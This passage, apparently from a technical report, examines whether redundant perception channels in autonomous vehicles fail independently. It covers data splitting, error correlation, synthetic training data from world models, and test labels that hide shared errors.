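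Letting each network see the three-dimensional digits from its own angle had a larger effect, with ρ averaging only about 0.25. The networks averaged about 75% accuracy, so two typical networks would both be wrong on about 11% of the digits. A second view therefore removes more than half of a single network's errors. A second network trained on its own half of the data removes about 38% of the errors for letters and about 22% for photographs. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a different view of the same objects can help more than different objects seen in the same way.

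### When half the data is worth it

Whether a split pays depends on how quickly a network improves with more data. If its error rate falls as n^(−α), where n is the number of training examples, a network trained on half of the data makes 2^α times as many errors. When error rates are small, both channels are wrong on about ρp of the inputs. Splitting therefore reduces joint failures only if

**ρ with shared data / ρ with split data > 2^α.**

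| α | Increase in each channel's error rate | ρ must fall by more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 7% | 7% |
| 0.3 | 23% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 29% |

If the networks that shared data in the experiment by Gottschalk and colleagues had twice as much as those that didn't, the accuracy figures imply an α of about 0.23 for letters and 0.29 for photographs. By this rule, splitting the data helps only if ρ falls by more than 15% for letters and 18% for photographs. It fell by 18% and 10% respectively. This agrees with the table of results, where splitting made roughly no difference for letters and made the results worse for photographs. When error rates are this high, the rule slightly overstates the benefit of splitting because it ignores the p² term, which splitting also increases.

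The rule also applies to new recordings. A developer who buys a second dataset can reserve it for the second channel or train both channels on all the data. Pooling is better if it would raise ρ by less than a factor of 2^α.

A developer with a very large fleet may have a small α for ordinary pedestrians, so splitting the data would reduce accuracy only slightly. The same developer may have only a few dozen recordings of wheelchair users, and halving those could reduce accuracy much more. It could split the common recordings and give both channels the rare ones, but then any label errors in the rare recordings would affect both channels.

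### What disagreement between networks implies

A second line of evidence does not depend on the puzzling accuracy figures. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks on small photographs and pictures of house numbers and counted how often the two gave different answers. They built on a 2020 finding by Nakkiran and Bansal that two networks trained on independent samples disagree about as often as each is wrong.

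This puts a lower limit on joint failures. Let ε be each network's error rate, B the share of inputs on which both are wrong, and D the share on which they disagree. Exactly one network is wrong on 2(ε − B) of the inputs, and on all of those the two must disagree. So 2(ε − B) cannot exceed D, and

**B ≥ ε − D/2.**

If D = ε, the fraction B of inputs on which both networks are wrong is at least ε/2. With two possible answers, B is exactly ε/2, because two wrong networks must give the same answer. With more possible answers, B can be higher.

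| Each network wrong | Both wrong, if independent | Both wrong, if D = ε | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | at least 5% | at least 0.44 |
| 1% | 0.01% | at least 0.5% | at least 0.49 |

If the pattern also holds for more accurate networks, a second network trained on its own sample would correct at most half of the first one's errors.

The equality is only approximate. When Jiang and colleagues trained the two networks on disjoint halves of the data, the error rate was typically 0.9 to 1.0 times the disagreement rate, so at least 44–50% of each network's errors were shared. When the networks had the same data but different random seeds, the ratio was 1.0 to 1.3, so at least 50–62% were shared. Disjoint data therefore lowers the minimum shared fraction somewhat, but leaves it far above the level expected if the networks failed independently.

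Jiang and colleagues use calibration to explain why the disagreement rate equals the error rate. If many training runs produce networks that detect whether an image region contains a pedestrian, there will be some regions on which a share q of the networks output yes. Two random networks disagree on such a region with probability 2q(1 − q). The runs are well calibrated as a group if a share q of these regions contain a pedestrian. A random network then outputs yes on an empty region with probability q(1 − q), and no on a region containing a pedestrian with the same probability, so its total error rate is also 2q(1 − q). The paper proves this for any number of classes, but does not prove that real networks will be calibrated.

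A guideline error breaks the calibration. If nearly every network trained on the labels classifies wheelchair users as background, two networks will rarely disagree about them, and both will be wrong nearly every time. The joint failure rate is then close to ε rather than ε/2.

In many cases, networks trained on one of four image styles (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches) and tested on another still disagreed about as often as they erred. The match was often closer for networks that started from weights pretrained on ImageNet than for those that started from random weights. Shared pretraining therefore did not make the networks agree on everything, but their disagreement was still compatible with sharing half of their errors.

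### A voting test with handwritten digits

The experiments so far had error rates of around 10% or more. Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, used an easier task, the handwritten digits of MNIST, on which their networks erred less than 1% of the time. They split the 60,000 training images in half, trained one network on each half, and added the two networks' scores to get a joint answer. They repeated this for three versions of the network, which differed in how many bits they used to store numbers.

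| Network version | Errors by two half-data networks voting | Errors by one network trained on everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 42 |
| 2 | 50 | 49 |
| 3 | 43 | 39 |

These are errors on 10,000 test images. Each vote was more accurate than either of its two networks, which were each trained on half the data, but no vote was more accurate than a single network trained on all of it. Doran and Reif consider the result promising because the vote came so close to the single network's accuracy. It is less encouraging for a developer choosing how to use a fixed dataset, since splitting the data requires a second network without improving accuracy.

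Pairs of different versions, both trained on all the images, made fewer errors, 34 to 37. In this test, sharing the data and varying the network slightly worked better than splitting the data. The results differ by only a few misclassified digits, so the ranking could change with another test set.

A vote that adds scores also differs from a vehicle that brakes when either channel reports a pedestrian. The important figure for such a vehicle is how often both networks are wrong, which Doran and Reif do not report for the split pairs. It can be worked out for the pairs that shared all the data. Each network misread 0.39–0.49% of digits, and both misread 0.24–0.27%, more than a hundred times the rate under independence, which gives a ρ of 0.53 to 0.67. These networks were far more accurate than the letter readers but still shared more than half their errors.

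### Varying the model or the input instead

Developers may be reluctant to hold data back from either channel. In *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability*, Machida names training data as one source of diversity, but says that in practice all available data goes into making the best model. His experiments therefore kept the training set fixed. On MNIST, the best of three algorithms was right on 98.91% of the digits, and at least one of the three was right on 99.34%. At least one was right on 99.71% with three neural network architectures, and on 99.58% with altered copies of the input image.

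His group, the Laboratory for System Dependability at the University of Tsukuba, has continued this work under the name N-version machine learning. Its overview page, *N-version Machine Learning System*, lists different training sets as one way to make versions differ, but its examples vary only the models and inputs.

The group's phrase "data diversification" can mislead here because it may refer to the images a finished system receives. *Characterizing Reliability of Three-version Traffic Sign Classifier System through Diversity Metrics* (Wen and Machida, 2023) cites the group's 2022 paper on data diversification as work on diversified input data in this sense. Wen and Machida gave three networks original, noisy and slightly rotated copies of each image from five traffic-sign datasets, and used the measured overlap between errors to predict the combined system's reliability. Most predictions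 were within 0.017 of the observed value. That may be close enough to choose between designs, but an error of 1.7 percentage points is too large to support a claim about rare joint failures.

In the group's latest study, *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) moved from classification to object detection. They recorded 2,000 images from each of five cameras on a car in the CARLA driving simulator. They measured the share of objects, averaged over images, that at least one detector handled correctly, counting both misses and false alarms as errors. For one detector the share was 80.6%.

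| What they added | With two | With five |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras, spaced 30 cm apart | 84.5% | 90.3% |
| Different detection models | 90.4% | 95.6% |

The choice of models strongly affected how often both were wrong on the same object. YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n, two detectors from the same family, were both wrong on 14.5% of objects. FCOS and SSD, which have different designs, were both wrong on 7.1%, although the average error rate in each pair was 19–20%. Based on the published averages, the correlation between the two models' errors (ρ) is roughly 0.7 for the first pair and 0.2 for the second.

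Gottschalk and colleagues, by contrast, found that architecture made almost no difference, but they only added a layer to a small network. FCOS and SSD differ much more. Nagao and Machida did not aim to vary the training data, so their results cannot show what splitting the data would have added. If the detectors were trained on different data, that could also explain part of the difference.

Li, Sarna and Lin trained several kinds of classifier on the same 2,000 CIFAR-10 photographs for *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025), a study from the insurer Munich Re and its subsidiary Hartford Steam Boiler. They too found that the type of model matters. The errors of two convolutional networks were strongly correlated with each other, but only weakly correlated with those of the other kinds of model. Sharing a training set therefore does not always lead to strongly correlated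 errors.

The study provides limited evidence about the effect of training data. Li and colleagues did not try to make the classifiers accurate, tested them on only 500 images, and used a different correlation measure, φK, whose values cannot be substituted for ρ. They also did not include a matching group of image classifiers trained on separate data. Another part of the study uses different datasets with a common pretrained model, but it correlates average error rates on separate test sets. Two models with similar averages could still fail on different inputs.

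*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, a 2026 paper, examines individual objects on which a camera detector and a lidar detector disagree. These disagreements can show where one sensor compensates for the other. But a pedestrian whom both detectors miss produces no disagreement, so this search would not find the failures that matter most in a redundant system.

### From small images to driving data

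The results on small image sets are good evidence against assuming independence. Correlations were high for letters, photographs and digits, at error rates from below 1% to above 30%, and the disagreement results support the same conclusion. Randomly splitting driving frames would probably not make failures much more independent, because the frames include near-duplicates.

Results from random splits of photographs are a poor guide to the correlation ρ for a split by place or fleet. A random split gives both halves the same mix of subjects, whereas two fleets may differ in their streets, sensors and labelling company. Those differences could reduce the correlation further. But some pedestrians are hard to see in any city, and the two fleets may still follow similar labelling guidelines.

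The harm from splitting the data may not be the same for driving data either. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have roughly equal numbers of images in each class, so halving them leaves thousands of examples per class. Driving data has millions of cars and perhaps a few dozen wheelchair users. A single value of α for the whole dataset would hide this difference, and a split could reduce joint failures on average while increasing them for the rarest road users.

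A brief search found no test since 2024 that trained object detectors on disjoint parts of a dataset and counted their joint misses, though one may exist. Such a test could use Argoverse 2, a public dataset covering six US cities. A researcher could train one detector on two cities and a second on another two, then compare this pair with two detectors that were both trained on all four, using images from the remaining two cities for testing. The researcher would need to report how often both detectors miss the same object, overall and for rare classes, because ρ alone can improve while the pair gets worse. All six cities share one annotation guideline, so the test would reveal little about guideline errors.

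## Does synthetic training data add diversity or new shared errors?

Dividing a dataset between two channels cannot give either one an example that the dataset lacks. A developer with no recordings of wheelchair users can generate images of them with software. These synthetic images can fill the gap in both channels' training sets, but if the same software generates the images for both, its mistakes become a new shared cause of failure.

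### Where synthetic images get their labels

A rendering simulator works much like a video game. In *Object Detection for Autonomous Driving in Chinese Rural Scenes*, Zhu, Lin and Wu (2026) built virtual villages in the game engine Unreal. They took models of buildings and market stalls from online libraries, placed vehicles along the roads, and used a crowd tool to create pedestrians with varied clothing. They randomly shifted the pedestrians' routes, which made their movements less regular. A virtual camera then moved along a set path.

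For each image, the software rendered a second version in which every class had its own colour. A script then drew a box around each connected patch of colour, so nobody had to do it by hand. To simulate lidar, a developer also needs a sensor model, which calculates where each laser beam points and how much light returns.

A **generative world model** is a neural network that has learned from videos how scenes look and change. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams*, describe how NVIDIA uses one to make labelled driving data:

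1. Software takes the road map and the three-dimensional boxes from a labelled recording and draws them as the car's camera would see them.
2. A language model rewrites the description of the scene, changing only the weather or the time of day.
3. The world model generates a video that matches the drawing and the description.
4. Another model adds the views from the car's other cameras.
5. A model that can judge videos discards those with visible faults, about 3% of the total.

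The boxes from the first step serve as labels for the new video, so any object missing from the original labels is also missing from the new ones. In NVIDIA's main dataset for this work, the original labels were themselves auto-labels.

### What synthetic data can remove

Synthetic data is most useful for objects that recording vehicles rarely encounter. Waymo has a world model that generates camera and lidar data for scenes with an elephant or a tornado (Waymo, 2026). Rendered labels should also contain few accidental errors, because the software itself places each pedestrian.

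The earlier wheelchair example shows how this could affect redundancy. In that example, each channel misses every wheelchair user (one pedestrian in 1,000) and 0.9% of other pedestrians. Suppose now that they miss wheelchair users because neither channel's recordings include any. Adding synthetic images of wheelchair users lets a channel detect 80% of real ones, but the images are unrealistic and raise its miss rate for other pedestrians from 0.9% to 1.2%.

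| Synthetic wheelchair users added to | Pedestrians missed by both channels |
|---|---|
| Neither channel | 0.108% |
| One channel | 0.031% |
| Both, and both still miss the same 20% of wheelchair users | 0.034% |
| Both, and their remaining misses are independent | 0.018% |

The synthetic images raise a channel's overall miss rate from 1.0% to 1.2%, so a developer testing that channel alone might reject them, even though they cut joint misses by more than two thirds. If both channels use the same simulator and keep the same blind spots, adding the images to both is slightly worse than adding them to one.

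### What synthetic data keeps or adds

Someone still has to think of including wheelchair users in synthetic data. The dataset that Ren and colleagues released has object classes for person, stroller, rider and animal, but not wheelchair. A text prompt can ask for almost anything, such as their example of a moose crossing a snowy street. But a moose that appears only in the prompt has no bounding box of its own, so it would either go unlabelled or fill a box meant for something else. The pipeline avoids this problem in its training data by changing only the weather and time of day. The seven versions it made of each clip add variety in conditions but no new kinds of road user.

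Correct labels on synthetic images may not cancel out wrong labels on real ones. If annotators left real wheelchair users unlabelled, a network that can tell rendered images from real ones could learn to detect wheelchair users only in the rendered images. Stanley and colleagues saw a similar effect when the wrong labels were on recognisable scanner images.

Labelling software can also introduce systematic errors. In the method used by Zhu and colleagues, all pedestrians have the same colour, so two who overlap in the image would form one patch and get one box. The software would make this mistake every time, whereas a human annotator might make it occasionally.

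A small stock of object models also limits the diversity of synthetic data. If a simulator has five wheelchair models, 10,000 images with one wheelchair per image will show each model about 2,000 times. Both channels might learn those five designs and miss a sixth. A second simulator would not help much if its developer took wheelchair models from the same online library.

Sensor effects are harder to reproduce. The lidar that Ren and colleagues modelled has 128 unevenly spaced beams, and the car moves during the roughly tenth of a second it takes to complete a scan. Converting the scans into images without allowing for the uneven spacing and the car's movement created false "ghost" pixels. Rain also reduces the number of laser points that return. Two lidar channels trained on a simulator that ignored this effect might both do poorly in rain.

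Generating camera and lidar training data with one world model could undo some of the benefit of using different sensors. One of NVIDIA's models generates lidar points from camera images. If a generated image shows a wheelchair with the wrong shape, the lidar points generated from it may have the same error.

A world model also inherits gaps from its training videos. According to *Cosmos 3* (2026), NVIDIA's report on its newer world model, the original videos contained relatively few rare driving scenes, and the model often struggled with them. NVIDIA added synthetic scenes to compensate. It also discarded images below a minimum aesthetic score, which may have removed some of the dark or blurred ones in which pedestrians are hardest to see.

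### Mixing real and synthetic driving data

Zhu et al. and Ren et al. each added synthetic data to a fixed amount of real data and tested the detectors on real images. The table gives average precision in per cent. Scores are comparable only within a row, because the rural study covers 14 classes, while the other scores are for vehicles only and use a different measure.

| Detector and real data | No synthetic data | Half as much as real | Equal amount |
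|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m, 4,200 rural images | 73.3 | 75.8 | 70.7 |
| RT-DETR-L, 4,200 rural images | 73.6 | 69.2 | 69.1 |
| BEVFormer, 2,000 NVIDIA clips | 29.9 | 33.2 | 33.7 |
| BEVFormer, 20,000 NVIDIA clips | 45.9 | 47.7 | 48.9 |
| BEVFormer, Waymo Open | 62.5 | 63.4 | 62.7 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that a moderate amount of synthetic data helps, but with half as much synthetic as real data, only five of their 13 detectors improved, while seven got worse and one stayed the same. The average score fell slightly, from 70.0 to 69.5. With equal amounts, the average fell to 66.9, and only one detector did better than with real data alone. They trained the real-only detectors on a different computer, which could account for some small differences.

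Ren and colleagues report more consistent gains, although they were testing their own company's generator. Synthetic data helped more when real data was scarce or the weather was bad. For lane detection in fog, adding half as much synthetic data as real data raised the F1 score by 9.4% with 2,000 real clips, but by only 2.4% with 20,000.

In another of their tests, adding synthetic data to 1,000 human-labelled clips helped about as much as collecting 9.3 times as many real clips. However, NVIDIA had generated the synthetic videos from the maps and boxes of 52,000 other recordings, so the detector also benefited indirectly from much more real data.

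Rare objects seem to benefit more than common ones. When *SynthDrive* (2025) added 20% synthetic data to nuScenes, average precision rose by 2.1% overall and by 4.0% for motorcycles. Results for lidar are mixed. Ren and colleagues raised the average from 24.0% to 25.0% by adding synthetic data to 1,000 real clips, but accuracy for cars fell slightly. In *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026), adding synthetic pedestrians slightly lowered a lidar detector's accuracy, unlike in the paper's camera experiments.

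The choice of synthetic scenes may matter less than the decision to use them. *Closed Loop Dynamic Driving Data Mixture for Real-Synthetic Co-Training* (2026) compared ways of choosing 50,000 synthetic samples for a driving planner. The planner scored 84.9 with uniform sampling and 85.6 with the best method.

These are average scores for single models, so they do not show whether two channels would miss the same pedestrians. The most useful experiment would train one channel on real data and the other on synthetic data, then count the pedestrians that both miss. Zhu et al. and Ren et al. instead mixed real and synthetic data within each model's training set.

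A channel trained only on synthetic data would probably be much less accurate. In *The Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Model Performance* (2025), detectors trained on up to 500 synthetic images did far worse than one trained on 160 real images. Such a channel could still be useful alongside a real-data channel if their errors were different enough. If the real-data channel missed 1% of pedestrians and the synthetic-data channel missed 10%, both would miss the same 0.40% of pedestrians at an error correlation of 0.1. For two real-data channels that each missed 1%, that figure would be 0.51% at a correlation of 0.5, but only 0.11% at 0.1. The weaker channel is therefore worthwhile only if it greatly reduces the correlation.

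### Many developers, one generator

NVIDIA launched Cosmos 3 on 1 June 2026 with weights that anyone can download, and named Li Auto as a user in the car industry (NVIDIA, 2026). Axios' *Nvidia expands AI push with Cosmos 3 world model* (2026) reports that Cosmos 3's training data included 400 million real and synthetic videos.

NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, a list of facts about Cosmos updated in August 2026, also names General Motors, Uber, Toyota Research Institute, Oxa and Xiaomi as users. The named users include the simulator CARLA and the synthetic-data supplier Parallel Domain. A car maker that bought data from two suppliers could therefore receive output from the same generator through both. The list does not show what each organisation uses Cosmos for, so a buyer would have to ask its suppliers whether this has happened.

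NVIDIA's later report, *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026), describes a version that simulates several cameras and lidar together. NVIDIA cautions that proving such a simulator meets users' needs "still requires independent validation".

Waymo built its world model on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and adapted it to Waymo's own lidar. Its engineers can change the car's actions, the road layout and other road users' behaviour, or describe a new scene in words. Waymo says the videos Genie 3 learned from allow the model to simulate situations its fleet has never encountered. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that Waymo published no benchmark results or independent evaluation. Simulated lidar data for an object such as an elephant are especially hard to check if no Waymo car has ever scanned one.

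Different generators can also share components. Cosmos 3 uses the video encoder of Wan2.2, another company's video model, and NVIDIA left that encoder unchanged during training. The encoder compresses video before the generator processes it. If it loses the details of small, distant pedestrians, data from both Cosmos 3 and Wan2.2 could have the same fault.

### Repeated training on generated data

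Generators now learn partly from synthetic images. In the middle stage of training *Cosmos 3*, 36% of the images were synthetic and 60% were ordinary real images. Repeatedly training new generators on the output of older ones can make the results less varied and less accurate, an effect researchers call model collapse.

Rare objects are especially vulnerable. Suppose each generator produces wheelchair users only 80% as often as they appear in its training data. Let a be their frequency in one training set, relative to real footage, and let s be the share of real footage in the next. Then

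**a(next) = s + (1 − s) × 0.8 × a.**

Starting from real footage alone, the frequency changes as follows:

| Training data in each round | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest generated data only | 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 10% real, 90% latest generated | 82% | 48% | 38% |
| 50% real, 50% latest generated | 90% | 84% | 83% |
| Original real data plus every generated batch, all equal in size | 90% | 74% | 66% |

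Including a fixed share of real footage stops the decline. The frequency levels off at 36% of its original value if a tenth of the footage is real, and at 83% if half is. Keeping all the old data only slows the decline, because the real share shrinks with each new batch. In every case the real footage has to include wheelchair users. A developer could also offset the loss by choosing generated clips that show them.

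The 80% figure is an assumption, and real generators may lose some objects faster than others. Two channels that use different descendants of the same generator could still lack the same objects, because the generator may have lost them before the two versions split.

### A test with two simulators

*RealDriveSim* (2025) comes close to a useful test of diversity. It trains detectors on different synthetic datasets and compares their average scores on real images. A team could extend this by recording which objects each detector misses:

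1. Choose two simulators that have different object libraries, labelling scripts and underlying generators.
2. Render the same number of images with each, covering the same conditions and classes.
3. Train two detectors on separate sets of images from simulator A and one on images from simulator B, using the same network design.
4. Set all three to the same false-alarm rate and run them on real images with carefully checked labels.
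5. Count the pedestrians missed by both A detectors, and those missed by one A detector and the B detector.

Suppose each detector misses 200 of 1,000 real pedestrians. If their misses were independent, any two detectors would share about 40 misses. If two detectors trained on data from simulator A share 150 misses, but one trained on data from A and one trained on data from simulator B share only 90, changing simulators has reduced the error correlation from 0.69 to 0.31.

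The team could then run a detector trained on real data on those 90 pedestrians. If it finds most of them, both simulators probably lack something that real footage contains, such as motion blur or certain clothing. If it misses them too, the pedestrians may just be hard to see. The test would need enough real wheelchair users, perhaps from staged recordings, since 1,000 ordinary pedestrians might include only one.

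## Can a shared test set reveal a shared error?

Testers can count the pedestrians that two channels both miss only if the test labels include those pedestrians. A test set labelled under the same guideline as the training data can hide a shared error, because the output of a channel that repeats the error matches the labels.

### How a 1% error disappears from the score

Suppose two channels have learned the same guideline error, which affects 1% of items. On the other 99%, each is wrong 2% of the time, independently. As with the two annotation teams earlier, both are wrong on about 1.04% of items. If the test labels contain the same guideline error, both channels match the labels on the affected 1% and are scored as correct. The test detects only the other joint failures, 99% × 2% × 2% ≈ 0.04% of items, so the measured rate of joint failure is about 1/26 of the true rate.

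A channel trained under a corrected guideline is marked wrong when it labels the affected items correctly, because its answers contradict the test labels. The table assumes that such a channel is wrong on 2% of all items and that every item has one of two possible labels.

| | Really wrong | Wrong according to the test |
|---|---|---|
| One channel, old guideline | 2.98% | 1.98% |
| One channel, corrected guideline | 2.00% | 2.96% |
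| Both channels, old guideline | 1.04% | 0.04% |
| One channel under each guideline | 0.06% | 0.04% |
| Both channels, corrected guideline | 0.04% | 1.00% |

A developer relying on this test would see no benefit from retraining one channel under the corrected guideline, although doing so would make joint failures about 17 times rarer. Retraining both channels would make the system look much worse on the test.

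The measured error correlation ρ between the two old channels is close to zero, while the true value is 0.33. A larger test set would not correct the estimate. With 10,000 items, the developer would count about four joint failures instead of 104, and with a million items about 400 instead of 10,400.

### What audits of test labels have found

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used software to flag suspicious labels in the test sets of ten popular benchmarks, then had people check them. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, but removing or correcting these did not change how the models ranked. Because the software compares labels with a model's predictions, it is likely to overlook consistent errors that the model has also learned, as are the label-cleaning methods described earlier.

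Random errors in test labels can also make two channels' errors seem more correlated than they are. If 3.3% of the test labels were flipped by chance, two channels with independent error rates of 2% would both appear to be wrong on 3.2% of items. The measured ρ would be 0.60, although the true value is zero.

For object detection, the most detailed audit concerns pedestrians in the driving dataset KITTI. KITTI's test labels are not public, so Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, relabelled 1,497 of the training images, which originally had 896 labelled pedestrians. The procedure had four steps:

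1. Several annotators marked every person they could find, adding anyone that others had overlooked.
2. For each box, 11 people answered whether it showed a real human, and 11 answered what the person was doing.
3. If the answers differed widely, another 11 people answered each question.
4. The researchers multiplied the share of "real human" answers by the share of "walking, running or standing" answers to get the probability that the box contained a pedestrian.

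The final labels are based on an average of 48 answers per box. In a check of 200 images, only about 0.5% of pedestrians seemed to be missing from the new labels.

Under the researchers' default criteria, the original labels omitted 228 pedestrians and had badly placed boxes around another 156. The share of missing or badly placed labels ranged from 18% to 49%, depending on whether the researchers counted very small figures, uncertain cases and regions that KITTI excludes. At 18%, more than half of the errors were badly placed boxes.

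Even this careful audit might not reveal a gap concerning wheelchair users, because they are sitting. The fourth step would give them a low probability of being pedestrians, however many people answered. That may be right for KITTI, which has a separate class for sitting people. But a developer using the audit to test a braking system would need to go back to the answers about whether each box shows a human.

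A later audit by the same group, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, also covers three other datasets. Expert reviewers estimated how many visible objects had no box:

| Dataset | Missing from the original labels | Missing from the new labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | 11.1% | 3.8% |
| COCO (everyday photographs) | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| Pascal VOC (everyday photographs) | 18.6% | 9.3% |

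Wrong classes were less common, at 1.4% to 3.9% of the original labels across the four datasets.

The KITTI results resemble the example of the corrected guideline. Grounding DINO, which had not been fine-tuned on KITTI, ranked fourth of six detectors against the original labels and first against the new ones. The paper suggests that many of the detector's apparent false alarms were real objects that had no label, though some had been left unlabelled on purpose. The paper describes the rankings across all four datasets as largely stable.

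Developers can search for such errors automatically by looking for detections that match no label, but this method can miss many of them. In the pedestrian audit, one detector found 186 of 330 label errors and another found 260. When the researchers included very small figures, up to 66% of the errors went undetected.

Grounding DINO's unmatched detections included nearly all the label errors in KITTI, but a reviewer would have to check about 56 boxes for each real error. Checking only the most confident of these detections would find 62% of the errors, and 57% of the boxes checked would be real errors. In Cityscapes, the same approach found 44% of the errors, and 28% of the boxes were real errors.

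When Penquitt and colleagues tried to correct labels by asking 11 people only whether each box showed a pedestrian, the answers introduced several hundred new errors. The researchers conclude that low-quality relabelling adds more errors than it removes.

### Boxes displaced by the lidar's scan time

Labels can also be wrong about where an object is. Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, found displaced boxes in Argoverse 2, TruckScenes and their own private dataset. A rotating lidar typically takes 100 milliseconds to scan its surroundings, but each box is supposed to show where an object was at one reference time. A car travelling at 30 metres per second moves 3 metres during the scan.

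Annotators apparently fitted boxes to the laser points without allowing for when the lidar recorded them. In one Argoverse 2 example, the box fits points recorded 30 milliseconds from the reference time. For a car travelling at 30 metres per second, that would put the box 0.9 metres from its correct position.

To correct the boxes, the researchers estimated each object's speed, acceleration and rate of turn, and used these estimates to shift each laser point to where it would have been at the reference time. They then searched for a series of box positions that fitted the shifted points and formed a physically possible path. The original boxes were up to 2.5 metres out of place, with the largest errors for fast-moving objects. Correcting them changed benchmark results by more than the typical gain of a new detection method over the previous best.

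If the displacement follows a consistent pattern, two channels trained on these boxes could both learn to place a fast car in the wrong position. Both would then score as accurate on a test set with the same displacement. A developer could apply the correction using only the existing recordings, without a new test drive. But because the correction starts from existing boxes, it cannot add a pedestrian whom annotators left out.

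### Why a limit on voting depends on the labels

In their simulator experiment, Nagao and Machida measured what they call coverage, the share of objects that at least one detector handled correctly. Certainty is their term for the share that all detectors handle correctly. Neither depends on how the system combines the detectors' outputs. For each image, both are shares of a list of all labelled objects and all false alarms from any detector.

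Suppose two detectors examine an image of a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both find the person, only one finds the bicycle, and neither finds the dog. Coverage, the share of objects found by at least one detector, is two thirds. Certainty, the share found by both, is one third.

The two measures limit what any vote can achieve:

**certainty ≤ reliability of the vote ≤ coverage.**

A vote keeps any answer that all detectors get right, but it cannot correct an error that they all make. For the five models in the experiment, certainty was 62.8% and coverage 95.6%, so a vote's reliability could fall anywhere between the two. The upper limit is hard to reach because the vote would always have to choose the right detector. For example, accepting every detection recovers objects that only one detector found, but it also keeps every false alarm.

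The limits hold only relative to the labels. Suppose an image shows ten labelled pedestrians, all found by both detectors, and one unlabelled wheelchair user:

| Detectors that find the wheelchair user | Coverage according to the labels | True coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100% | 91% |
| One | 100% | 100% |
| Both | 91% | 100% |

If neither detector finds the wheelchair user, that person is not on the list. If both detect the person, the list contains a shared false alarm, and coverage falls. The measured upper limit can therefore be higher or lower than the true one.

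This was less of a problem in Nagao and Machida's experiment, because the CARLA simulator generated the bounding boxes and no annotator could leave one out. They plan further experiments on KITTI and COCO, where auditors have found many missing boxes.

### References that do not repeat the error

A test can reveal a shared error if its reference was made in a different way. *On the risk of manual annotations in 3D confocal microscopy image segmentation*, by Sonneck, Zhao and Chen, shows how large the difference can be. The study used three-dimensional images of cell nuclei in which a dye marks the DNA. Diffraction blurs the edges of the nuclei, especially along the microscope's axis, so annotators cannot see exactly where a nucleus ends.

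The cells had been genetically modified so that a protein in the envelope around the nucleus also glowed. This gave a second image with a much clearer boundary, and software extracted the shape of each nucleus from it. Doctoral students outlined 560 nuclei using only the DNA image. Compared with the shapes from the envelope image, they overestimated the volume by an average of 32% with one annotation tool and 59% with another.

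The network EmbedSeg learned this error. It overestimated the volume of nuclei in new images by about 30% when trained on the first set of manual outlines, but by only 4% when trained on the biological reference. The choice of labels mattered less for another network, StarDist-3D, whose average volume error was 17.5% with manual outlines and 15.2% with the reference.

A test against manual outlines would have been misleading. If those outlines were also 32% too large, the first EmbedSeg network would have seemed almost exactly right, and the better one would have seemed to draw nuclei about a fifth too small. Comparing the two sets of manual outlines would have shown that they disagreed, but not that both were too large.

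Road scenes do not have glowing boundaries, but developers can use several other references:

| Reference | Errors it can reveal | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Blind relabelling under another guideline | Gaps and wrong rules in the first guideline | Gaps in both guidelines, and objects that the recording does not show |
| A different sensor | Objects and edges that the first sensor records poorly | Objects that neither sensor records, and wrong rules about what to label |
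| Physical measurement | Wrong positions and sizes, and misses of objects placed in the scene | Misses of objects that nobody thought to place there |

**Blind relabelling** can be done on existing recordings, but the new labels will have errors of their own. In the 1% example, suppose a new team relabels the test set under a second guideline, which is wrong on a different 1% of items. Even without accidental slips, both channels then differ from the new labels on 2% of items, but are wrong on only about half of those. In a test set of 10,000 items, a reviewer would have to examine about 200 cases and would need some basis other than the original guideline for deciding them.

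A different sensor is most useful if it played no part in making the labels. The long-range lidar that Schwarzkopf and colleagues used to check distance estimates from cameras is an example. The original nuScenes lidar would be a poor reference for finding pedestrians missed by a camera network trained on nuScenes, because annotators labelled only objects that lidar or radar had detected.

Physical measurement, such as recording a wheelchair user at known positions, depends least on annotators. It is expensive and covers only staged scenes, so it probably works best for checking for specific suspected errors.

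### Estimating error rates without labels

If reference labels are unreliable, an analyst can compare the channels' outputs with each other instead. The channels can agree on a wrong answer, so the analyst must assume how often that happens.

The usual assumption is that the channels' errors are independent. Let e₁ and e₂ be the error rates of channels 1 and 2. If there are two possible answers, the channels agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the share of items on which they agree is a₁₂ = e₁e₂ + (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂). Rearranging gives

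**(1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂) = 2a₁₂ − 1.**

Three channels form three pairs, which give three such equations. If every channel is right more than half the time, the analyst can solve the equations for the three error rates without any labels. The Dawid–Skene model for combining annotators' labels relies on the same kind of independence.

Suppose three channels share the 1% guideline error and otherwise fail independently at 2%. Any two of them agree on 96.12% of items. Solving the equations gives an error rate of 1.98% for each channel, but the true rate is 2.98%. The equations also estimate that two channels are both wrong on 0.04% of items, but the true figure is 1.04%. Both estimates are almost identical to those from the faulty test set.

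The three agreement rates cannot show whether the assumption is wrong, because they are just enough to determine three error rates. Estimating the correlations as well would require more information, such as a sample checked against an independent reference. Agreement between channels still helps to detect when one of them gets worse.

### How many items does a test need?

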